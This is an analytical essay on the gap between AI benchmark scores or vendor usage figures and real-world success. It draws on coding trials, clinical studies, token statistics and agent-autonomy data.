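A different mix of tasks can change which model does best as well as how well it does. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on machine translations of the English benchmark MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Where the local test covered similar school subjects, the two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall correlation as high as 0.89, which means about 94% of pairs of models came out in the same order. For questions about Swedish people and events, the correlation was 0.51, or about 75% of pairs. Adding the translated score to a model's size and command of Swedish did not significantly improve predictions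 of how it would do on these questions. The Swedish test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so the format may explain part of the difference.

When benchmark tasks differ in difficulty from the tasks in use, the resulting error in the measured gap between two models has a mathematical limit. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) places tasks on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measures the average distance they would have to move to match the intended use. If the gap between the models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the error is at most L times that distance. For example, if the gap can change by at most 5 points per 0.1 of difficulty and the average distance is 0.2, the error is at most 10 points. A model that leads by 12 points on the benchmark will then also lead in use, but a model that leads by 6 might not.

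Gans recommends that developers publish scores by task category, so that each buyer can apply its own weights. When a developer publishes only an average, Gans suggests at least asking for a measure of spread, such as the score on the worst tenth of categories.

### Different working conditions

Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and a definite end. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work outside coding. They expected improvement on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks were so self-contained that high scores would not mean AI could do a job from start to finish. A job may contain dozens of such tasks, and a mistake in one can ruin the result.

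If a job has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step job succeeds 36% of the time at 95% per step and 82% of the time at 99% per step. A four-point gain on a benchmark of single steps can therefore more than double the success rate on long jobs.

Retries raise the chance that a step succeeds. Suppose a check, such as a test suite or a human reviewer, detects a share d of failed steps, and the model retries each detected failure once with the same chance of success, p. Each step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) × d × p, which is 98.8% when p is 95% and d is 80%.

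| Steps in the job | No retries | One retry, 80% of failures noticed | One retry, all failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 60% | 89% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 79% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 55% | 88% |

Noticing failures matters more than allowing many attempts, because nobody retries a step that seems to have worked. If the check misses one failure in five, unlimited retries raise the success rate of the 20-step job only from 79% to 81%.

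A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how its output is checked, as an experiment with an older coding model shows. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same statistical task 20 times. Each time, it wrote a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets that it could not see. Three of the programs crashed. Five more ran but produced extreme errors, which in two cases exceeded 100 billion standard deviations. The other 12 avoided such errors, but none matched the best human entries in the original competition.

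The same model can have different success rates depending on how the user checks its output. A user who reran the model only after a crash would end up with a usable program about 71% of the time (12 / 17), compared with 60% on a single attempt. A user who looked at the output would probably also notice four of the five extreme errors, since the estimates were off by more than a thousand standard deviations. Rerunning those too would raise the success rate to about 92% (12 / 13).

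These calculations assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If a model always fails at a certain kind of step, retrying is useless unless the reviewer's comments contain new information. This is why METR's rule of one attempt without comments is so important. If maintainers accepted half of a model's changes at first, and the model used their comments to fix 60% of the rest, the final acceptance rate would be 80%. Half of the changes would need a second round of review, and a firm should count that time against the benefit.

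### Medical exams and clinical records

Medicine is useful for comparison because models have long been tested on licensing exams and hospitals have records of real patients with the same conditions. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions, and matched each to 10 clinical notes whose assessment and plan contained the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis. They then tested models on both the questions and the notes.

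GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the matched notes, while Llama 3 fell only from 54% to 48%. Across the seven models, rankings on the exam had almost no relation to rankings on the notes. Answering a particular exam question correctly also did little to predict success on the matching notes. When GPT-4 had answered the exam question correctly, it was right on 29% of the matching notes, compared with 28% overall.

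However, the two tests differed in several ways. Only the exam offered a list of possible answers. Cases with the same diagnosis may also differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, so we can infer little from its 28% about how often it would have been wrong. The models are also old. A later model, o1-preview, reached 96% on MedQA, according to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 clinical benchmarks.

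*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) isolated one of these changes. It contains 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in the care of 976 pregnant patients at a Chinese hospital. In one version, the model received only the facts needed for the decision. In another, it received the patient's full record up to that point, which averaged about 31,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The question and answer options stayed the same.

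All 17 models did worse with the full record. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%, so its error rate rose by half. The other models fell by about 8 to 23 points. As records got longer, accuracy fell and models made less use of the relevant facts. The researchers tested small and medium-sized models and switched off extended reasoning in the open ones, so the strongest current systems may lose less. But each model is compared with itself, so the results are good evidence that finding the facts is a separate difficulty from knowing the medicine.

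Letting three of the models search the record for what they needed recovered part of the loss, raising their average accuracy from 59.6% to 64.2%. Giving them a summary of the record, updated weekly, instead lowered it to 57.9%. A hospital that tested only one of these arrangements could be misled about the other.

Xiang and colleagues also looked at 240 patients with two decisions each, which tests the assumption that errors are independent. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the second decision right 61% of the time after getting the first right, and 49% of the time after getting it wrong. For Gemini 3 Flash, the difference was less than one percentage point. When errors cluster, more patients get entirely correct advice than the pⁿ formula predicts, but patients with one error are more likely to have another.

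*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) points out that exam questions contain everything needed to answer them, while clinicians have to gather information as they go. This is even harder for members of the public. In the randomised trial *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, participants used a model to work through medical scenarios, and the researchers compared their results with the model's score on MedQA questions about the same conditions. GPT-4o's MedQA score was higher than its users' success rate in all 20 comparisons. Across the three models tested, several MedQA scores above 80% corresponded to user success rates below 20%.

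### Combining the adjustments

Multiplying a benchmark score by a series of overall corrections can give the wrong answer, because the corrections depend on each other. If reviewers at the firm in the earlier table accept 90% of the routine work that passes the benchmark's tests, 70% of the moderate work and 50% of the hard work, the success rates for the three types are 88.2%, 63% and 30%. Weighted by the firm's mix of work, these rates average 51.5%, compared with a benchmark score of 91.8%.

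The shortcut of multiplying the 76.6% score that the firm's mix implies by 81.5%, the average acceptance rate on the benchmark's mix of passing work, gives 62.4%, which is about 11 points too high. This is because the reviewers are strictest about hard work, and the firm has far more of it than the benchmark does.

The firm can estimate these rates by trying the model on a sample of its own past jobs, with its usual tools, reviewers and number of revisions. With 100 reviews, the most precise estimate of the overall success rate would come from about 15 routine jobs, 33 moderate ones and 52 hard ones, because the hard jobs are both common and unpredictable. The standard error would be about 4.4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a success rate of 52% from the 92% on the benchmark, but too large to choose between two models that differ by five points.

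## Reading published usage figures

A firm that has not run its own trial may have only the developer's usage figures. Volume figures count users, requests or tokens. Autonomy figures describe how much people let an agent do alone, such as how long it runs before stopping and how often users approve its actions automatically or interrupt it. Difficulty figures estimate how hard the requested tasks are. None of these measures the quality of the work. All three tend to rise when models improve, but prices, default settings, new users and product changes also affect them.

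### Users, requests and tokens

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) gives some of the broadest token counts, because developers use the company's marketplace to access models from dozens of laboratories. The marketplace processed 3.13 quadrillion tokens in the year to November 2026, 25 times as many as in the year before.

Falling prices explain some of that growth. Between early January and late November, paid tokens rose 52-fold while spending rose 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84% (8.4 / 52 ≈ 0.16). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 78% of tokens in the week of November 23, but customers spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models, so a closed-model token cost roughly ten times as much as an open-weight one. A ranking by tokens therefore favours cheap models. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, a version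 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week and Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth, but this is not evidence that the DeepSeek model is more capable.

Agents also use far more tokens per request than people do. OpenRouter classifies its customers' access keys by behavior, such as how often they call tools. Keys classed as agentic accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, but only 21% of requests in November 2026. In October, their average request used 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for keys classed as human. About 99% of the tokens agents used were input, because an agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step.

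This re-reading makes token counts grow faster than the amount of work done. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to an agent's history and the agent resends the whole history each time. A 10-step job processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens, and a 20-step job processes 210,000. If the second job took 20 steps only because the first 10 went wrong, it used nearly four times as many tokens to complete the same amount of work.

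In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used public prices and benchmark scores and found a similar gap between tokens and finished work. The price per token for a given quality of model fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raised token use faster than token prices fell.

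User counts depend heavily on the product. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. The paper's chart of this growth marks the launch of the Mac and Windows apps, the opening of Codex to free accounts, and an update for office work. Any of these could bring in users without a change to the model.

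Usage also differed greatly among people who could use the same models. In the four weeks to June 11, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users with organisational accounts and almost all of OpenAI's own staff. Johnston and colleagues reason that if adoption depended only on capability, it would be similar wherever the same model was available. Within OpenAI, Codex's share of output tokens in departments such as legal and recruiting rose from about 20% in early April to about 75% a month later, while the company was running training sessions to promote it.

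The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025. But Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future, with Some Surprises* (2026) points out that output tokens are not the same as completed work, better work or economic value.

The share of tokens that comes from an agent depends on how the developer averages it. The average engineer with an organisational account produced 26.8% of their tokens on Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all the tokens these engineers generated. The per-engineer average describes typical engineers, while the share of all tokens mostly describes the heaviest users. For example, if three engineers each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT and a fourth generates 20,000 in Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 25% and the group's is 87%.

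OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares firms in the top tenth for output tokens per active user with firms in the middle tenth. The top firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user in January and 8.3 times as many in June, although both groups had access to the same models. Some gap is inevitable because OpenAI groups the firms by the same measure it compares. Neither this grouping nor access to better models explains why the gap tripled.

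### How much users let an agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* draws on Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers built on its models. The running-time figures come from Claude Code, so they mostly describe programming.

Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Most other percentiles barely moved, so the headline that Claude Code was working alone for longer applies to only a tiny share of its use.

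A turn may be long because the task is hard, but also because software tests run slowly or the model's attempts fail repeatedly. A faster model does the same work in a shorter turn. For example, Anthropic offers a mode of one model that generates output 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the model spent the whole turn generating output.

New users can lower the figure too. Suppose 1,000 of a million turns last longer than 45 minutes, which puts the 99.9th percentile at 45 minutes. If newcomers then add a million short turns, only 0.05% of turns last longer than 45 minutes and the 99.9th percentile falls, even though existing users behave as before. This may have happened in early 2026. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests possible reasons, including that the user base doubled and that people returned from holiday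 hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the increase as users gradually coming to trust the tool, but notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may have changed the setting to suit their preferences.

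A selection effect may also explain part of the increase. The data covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to approve actions automatically from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the increase came from experience.

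Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. This increase alone doesn't show that Claude worked worse for experts. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when they see a problem. An interruption also doesn't always mean failure. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 7% of cases the user had received enough help to continue alone.

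### The evidence for a deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that there was a deployment overhang, meaning that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily while the company released new models. If capability alone determined their length, Anthropic would expect a jump with each release. It takes the steady growth as a sign that other factors also contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

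The other part of the argument is that Anthropic's own staff gave Claude more independence and got better results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

This evidence shows that capability is not the only influence on autonomy, but it supports an overhang less strongly. The turn lengths don't show whether the longest turns ended well. The staff figures do include success, but the models changed over the period they cover. Staff may have given Claude more freedom because newer models could use it, in which case autonomy was keeping up with capability. A better test would keep the model fixed, ask randomly chosen users to let it run for longer, and check whether its success rate fell.

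Anthropic also mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, and compares it with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. The roughly sevenfold difference does not measure the overhang, because METR's figure is the time a human expert would need for the task, while Anthropic's is the time Claude spent running. If Claude worked ten times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn would equal seven hours of human work, more than METR's figure.

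The conditions differ too. METR's tasks involved no human interaction, while Claude Code stops to ask questions and users interrupt it, so a single job may take many turns. METR's figure also corresponds to a 50% chance of success, while Anthropic included turns whether or not they succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable. It still concludes that together they suggest users give models less latitude than they can handle, but the comparison adds little evidence for this.

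The doubled success rate is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives no starting value. Very different changes would all count as a doubling:

| Success rate in August | Success rate in December | Failures per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 95, then 90 |
| 25% | 50% | 75, then 50 |
| 45% | 90% | 55, then 10 |

Claude still fails at nearly everything in the top row, and in the bottom row staff could hand over most of their hardest work. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so if the rate truly doubled, Claude succeeded on at most half of these tasks in August. The doubling alone doesn't establish anything more about how high the rate was. Claude also sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged which had succeeded. If the work staff brought to the top level was somewhat easier by December, the rate would have risen without any improvement in the model.

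### How hard the requested tasks are

Johnston and colleagues estimated the difficulty of what people asked Codex to do, using a 0.1% random sample of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. A small model, GPT-5 mini, estimated how many minutes of hands-on work each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of active users who made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

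These percentages count users who made at least one such request, so they would rise if people merely used Codex more often. If 1% of all requests are long, a user who makes 10 requests has about a 10% chance of making at least one long request, and a user who makes 50 has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

If users are alike and requests are independent, the same formula implies that requests per user would have to rise by a factor of ln(1 − later share) / ln(1 − earlier share) to produce the reported increases. This factor is ln(0.298) / ln(0.646), or about 2.8, for the one-hour figures and about 14 for the eight-hour figures. No single increase in requests fits both, so heavier use alone probably does not explain the change. A larger proportion of requests must have been very long, at least by the model's estimates. But different people may have been making the requests, because the number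 of Codex users grew rapidly in those months.

To check the estimates, the researchers had GPT-5 mini predict solving times for 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its predictions correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. They were generally longer than those solvers' times, which the researchers attribute partly to competitive programmers being exceptionally fast.

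The check is evidence that the model can tell simple tasks from complicated ones, but it does not show that the estimates in minutes are right. Doubling every estimate would leave both correlations unchanged, but many four-hour requests would then count as eight-hour ones. Codeforces problems are also self-contained puzzles for timed contests, so they are a poor test of estimates for a full day's work on an existing program. A consistent error would affect the trend less than the percentages in any one month.

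How people divide up their work can also affect the figures. In May 2026, the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. Users tend to ask for the whole job first and then for corrections. Someone who learns to describe a project in one long request instead of eight short ones raises the measured difficulty without doing different work.

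Anthropic had a model estimate what the work in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings as a reference. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. It also rose within separate kinds of work, by about 43% for building software and 32% for fixing it, so a shift from one kind to another does not explain the increase. Anthropic considers the prices too coarse to take literally as dollar amounts and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

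Both studies measure what users attempted. A request to build a complete application counts as a long and valuable task even if the agent produces something useless. Rising difficulty may still be indirect evidence of capability, since people would probably stop assigning long tasks if the agent kept failing at them. But free access and curiosity could also encourage ambitious requests, particularly from new users who have not yet learned what the system does badly.

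### The user's expertise

The same model can do more when the user understands the task. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. It considered how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating did not depend on being a programmer, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by specifying exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and noticing the case it gets wrong.

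On average, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. A change in who uses the product can therefore look like a change in the model. If half of prompts come from novices and half from experts, the average is 8.5 actions per prompt. If the experts' share rises to 80%, the average rises 25% to 10.6, even though the model is the same.

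Expertise explains only part of this gap, because experts also bring different work. When Anthropic adjusted for the kind and estimated value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41) and 63% more output. Without the adjustment, experts' prompts led to 140% more actions and over 400% more output than novices'.

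Expertise seemed to matter most when something went wrong. Of the sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Job title mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

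The link between expertise and success may be partly circular, because Claude judged both from the same transcript. A user whose session goes smoothly needs little correction, which may make that user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, but this does not remove the problem. Rating expertise before the session, from a test or work history, would avoid it.

In a typical Claude Code session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Because the outcome depended on people's decisions as well as Claude's, a developer's usage figures may fit a firm of specialists much better than a firm of beginners.

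### Whether usage follows benchmark gains

If usage figures are evidence of capability, usage should grow fastest where models have improved most. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examined this for companies that pay for ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the average active user's weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models grew 3.5-fold between April 20 and November 22. Requests to all models grew 1.4-fold, so the advanced models' share of requests rose about 2.5-fold (3.5 / 1.4). OpenAI released three families of models around that time, but a change in the default model or in usage limits could also cause this shift.

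To measure improvement, the researchers used GDPval, a benchmark of self-contained professional tasks that OpenAI describes as covering 44 occupations. Graders compare a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result when OpenAI introduced the benchmark, with output at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons on 220 tasks. The benchmark's paper, *GDPval* (2025), found that models did better with more reasoning effort, more information about the task, and more supporting software and instructions.

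The researchers compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales. In departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, the share of use going to advanced models tended to grow faster, with a correlation of 0.34. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so differences in benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments (0.34² ≈ 0.12). The rest reflects other influences and chance.

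With only 19 departments, the correlation itself is very uncertain. The usual way to find an approximate 95% interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.34 / 0.66) ≈ 0.354

The standard error is 1 / √(19 − 3) = 0.25, so the interval for z is 0.354 ± 1.96 × 0.25, or −0.136 to 0.844, which converts to correlations of −0.14 to 0.69. The data is compatible with a fairly strong relationship, with none, and with a slight tendency for usage to grow more slowly where benchmark gains were larger. The interval around a correlation of 0.34 would exclude zero only with at least 34 departments.

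OpenAI's researchers conclude that benchmarks may help forecast usage but do not capture everything that influences it. Given the interval, even the claim about forecasting is tentative. The 12% is not an estimate of capability's share of the growth in usage, because comparing departments cannot detect an improvement they all share. If a new model became more useful to every department by the same amount, that improvement could cause all of the growth and still leave a correlation near zero.

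## Checking whether the work succeeded

Usage figures show that people tried a system, but a buyer also needs to know whether it did the job. To find out, someone has to compare the results with what would have happened without the system. The table ranks five ways of doing this, from weakest to strongest, by how well each rules out other explanations for a good result.

| Design | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
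|---|---|---|
| Users' own reports | People believe the system helped | Whether it did |
| Accepted outputs | Someone thought the work was good enough to keep | Whether the work was correct, and how much other work they rejected |
| Before-and-after comparison | Results improved after people adopted the system | Whether something else caused the improvement |
| External validation on new data | The system's answers are accurate on cases its developer did not choose | Whether anyone acts on the answers or benefits from them |
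| Randomised trial | Access to the system caused the improvement | Whether the same would happen with other people, tasks or models |

The ranking assumes that researchers carry out each design well. If the people in a trial keep their most suitable tasks out of it, a careful before-and-after comparison may be more informative.

### What users report and accept

Surveys are cheap and can cover work that nobody has measured. METR (2026) calls them flawed but useful, and thinks their worst problem is that people struggle with complex numerical questions. "How much faster does AI make you?" is one such question, because answering it means imagining the same work without AI.

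Programmers can misjudge whether AI saved them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

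Patients can even be more satisfied with worse care. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied patients of Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Of the patients who had received inappropriate medication, 7.9% went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Some patients may have been content because they got the drugs they wanted.

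Accepted work is better evidence, because someone has at least decided to keep it. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes that OpenAI had merged into Codex's public code between April 2025 and mid-June 2026. For each change, three AI models read the description, the programmers' notes and a sample of the code. They then estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who already knew the project would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and divided the hours evenly among the days the contributor had worked on the change. It then totalled each day's hours for 41 core contributors.

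In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these working days produced work that would have taken a person at least 24 hours unaided, more than anyone could do in a day. A year earlier the share was 2.0%, but that was only about two days out of 101. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 0.7%. The share has clearly risen since then, but the size of the increase depends on the starting quarter.

The number of hours is less certain than the trend. The three models ranked the changes almost identically, but on a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The estimates were at least 12 hours on 25% of days, so if the true hours were double the estimates, those days would come to 24 hours or more. The method comes from an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts at METR, where the models' estimates were within a factor of two or three of human ones. Epoch AI cautions that this check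 does not apply to its own estimates, because its models saw finished code and not transcripts.

Epoch AI also treats its figures as an upper limit on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. For example, an engineer might merge an elaborate settings page that would take 30 hours to build by hand, when a five-hour version would have been enough without AI. The estimate counts 30 hours of work done by AI, although the engineer would have spent only five.

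This analysis assumes that the merged work succeeded, because Epoch AI instructed its models to treat every merged change as successful output. If OpenAI's staff merged a faulty change and removed it a week later, the hours for the original change still counted. The data also leaves out work that the staff discarded, so it can't give a success rate. Unlike the outside maintainers who reviewed benchmark solutions for METR, the people who accepted this code have a stake in the tool, because they work for the company that sells Codex. They know Codex's weaknesses, can repair its mistakes quickly, and may tolerate flaws that a customer would not.

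An organisation can instead judge AI output by the standard it sets for its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two models at the top of its capability index. This is only one employer's judgement, but Epoch AI was not assessing its own product.

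### Comparisons over time and with outside data

In 2019 and 2020, before it used AI, Penda Health added decision trees for common conditions to its medical-record software. Its records show that the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. But Penda was also making other efforts to improve quality at the time, so we can't tell from this simple before-and-after comparison how much of the rise the decision trees caused.

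*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses a comparison group to estimate the effect of AI coding tools. It draws on 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings from 718 firms that adopted the tools at different times. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at firms that have not yet adopted a tool from the change at firms that have. If an adopter's monthly output rises from 100 to 130 code changes while output at the other firms rises from 100 to 115, the estimated effect is 15 code changes, not 30.

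Chen and Stratton found that AI made coding more productive but did not increase the firms' software output by as much. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. A study that measured only coding would have overstated the benefit to the firms.

The method works only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other firms. A firm that buys AI tools just after hiring 20 engineers would probably have increased its output anyway, and the calculation would count that increase as part of the AI's effect.

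In external validation, outsiders run the finished system on their own cases and compare its answers with what happened. This avoids having to guess what would have happened otherwise, at least for systems that make predictions. A well-known historical case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a statistical formula that warns when hospital patients may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a medical-records company, developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

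In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

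Epic's sepsis prediction model scored 0.63 in Michigan. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reported that Epic's own fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model's advantage over guessing was 0.13 in Michigan, at most half the 0.26 to 0.33 in Epic's figures.

Part of the explanation is that Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. The researchers excluded warnings that came after a clinician had intervened, since these are too late to help. They also defined the onset of sepsis differently. One of them said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition relied on billing codes and was not the one that matters to patients.

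The Michigan figure does not apply everywhere either. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of several hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or multiple conditions. A hospital considering such a model would need to test it on its own patients. Even if the model proved accurate, the test would not show whether staff would respond to its warnings in time.

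### Trials with programmers

A randomised trial can measure the effect of using a system because chance decides who uses it, so any other differences between the groups are also due to chance. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took an average of two hours each. For each task, the researchers in effect flipped a coin to decide whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they could not make AI look more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

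On raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI. But the tasks assigned to AI by coin flip happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Adjusting for this gave the estimate of 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large, complex code. The AI produced unreliable output and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Several of these conditions would not apply to a new project or to programmers working on unfamiliar code, so the trial did not show that AI slowed programmers down in general. The models used in the trial are also long out of date.

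*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that METR began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the 10 programmers from the original trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more).

METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable because of selection effects. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Times were also unreliable because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran.

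Leaving tasks out of a trial can change its result substantially. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. If the programmer submits all ten, the measured average saving is 21.5%. If the programmer holds back the three on which AI helps most, it is 5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the withheld tasks never enter the trial.

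The original trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reports withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the later data, which gave an overall speedup of about 6%. The estimate rose to 20% under assumptions chosen to allow for large gains among the missing tasks and people. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than its data showed, but regards the data as very weak evidence of how much larger.

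METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, run in November, in which every participant used AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI. But the pilot compares two models on one task, so it does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

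### Trials with a clinical assistant

Penda Health and OpenAI together studied AI Consult, an assistant that Penda built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship.

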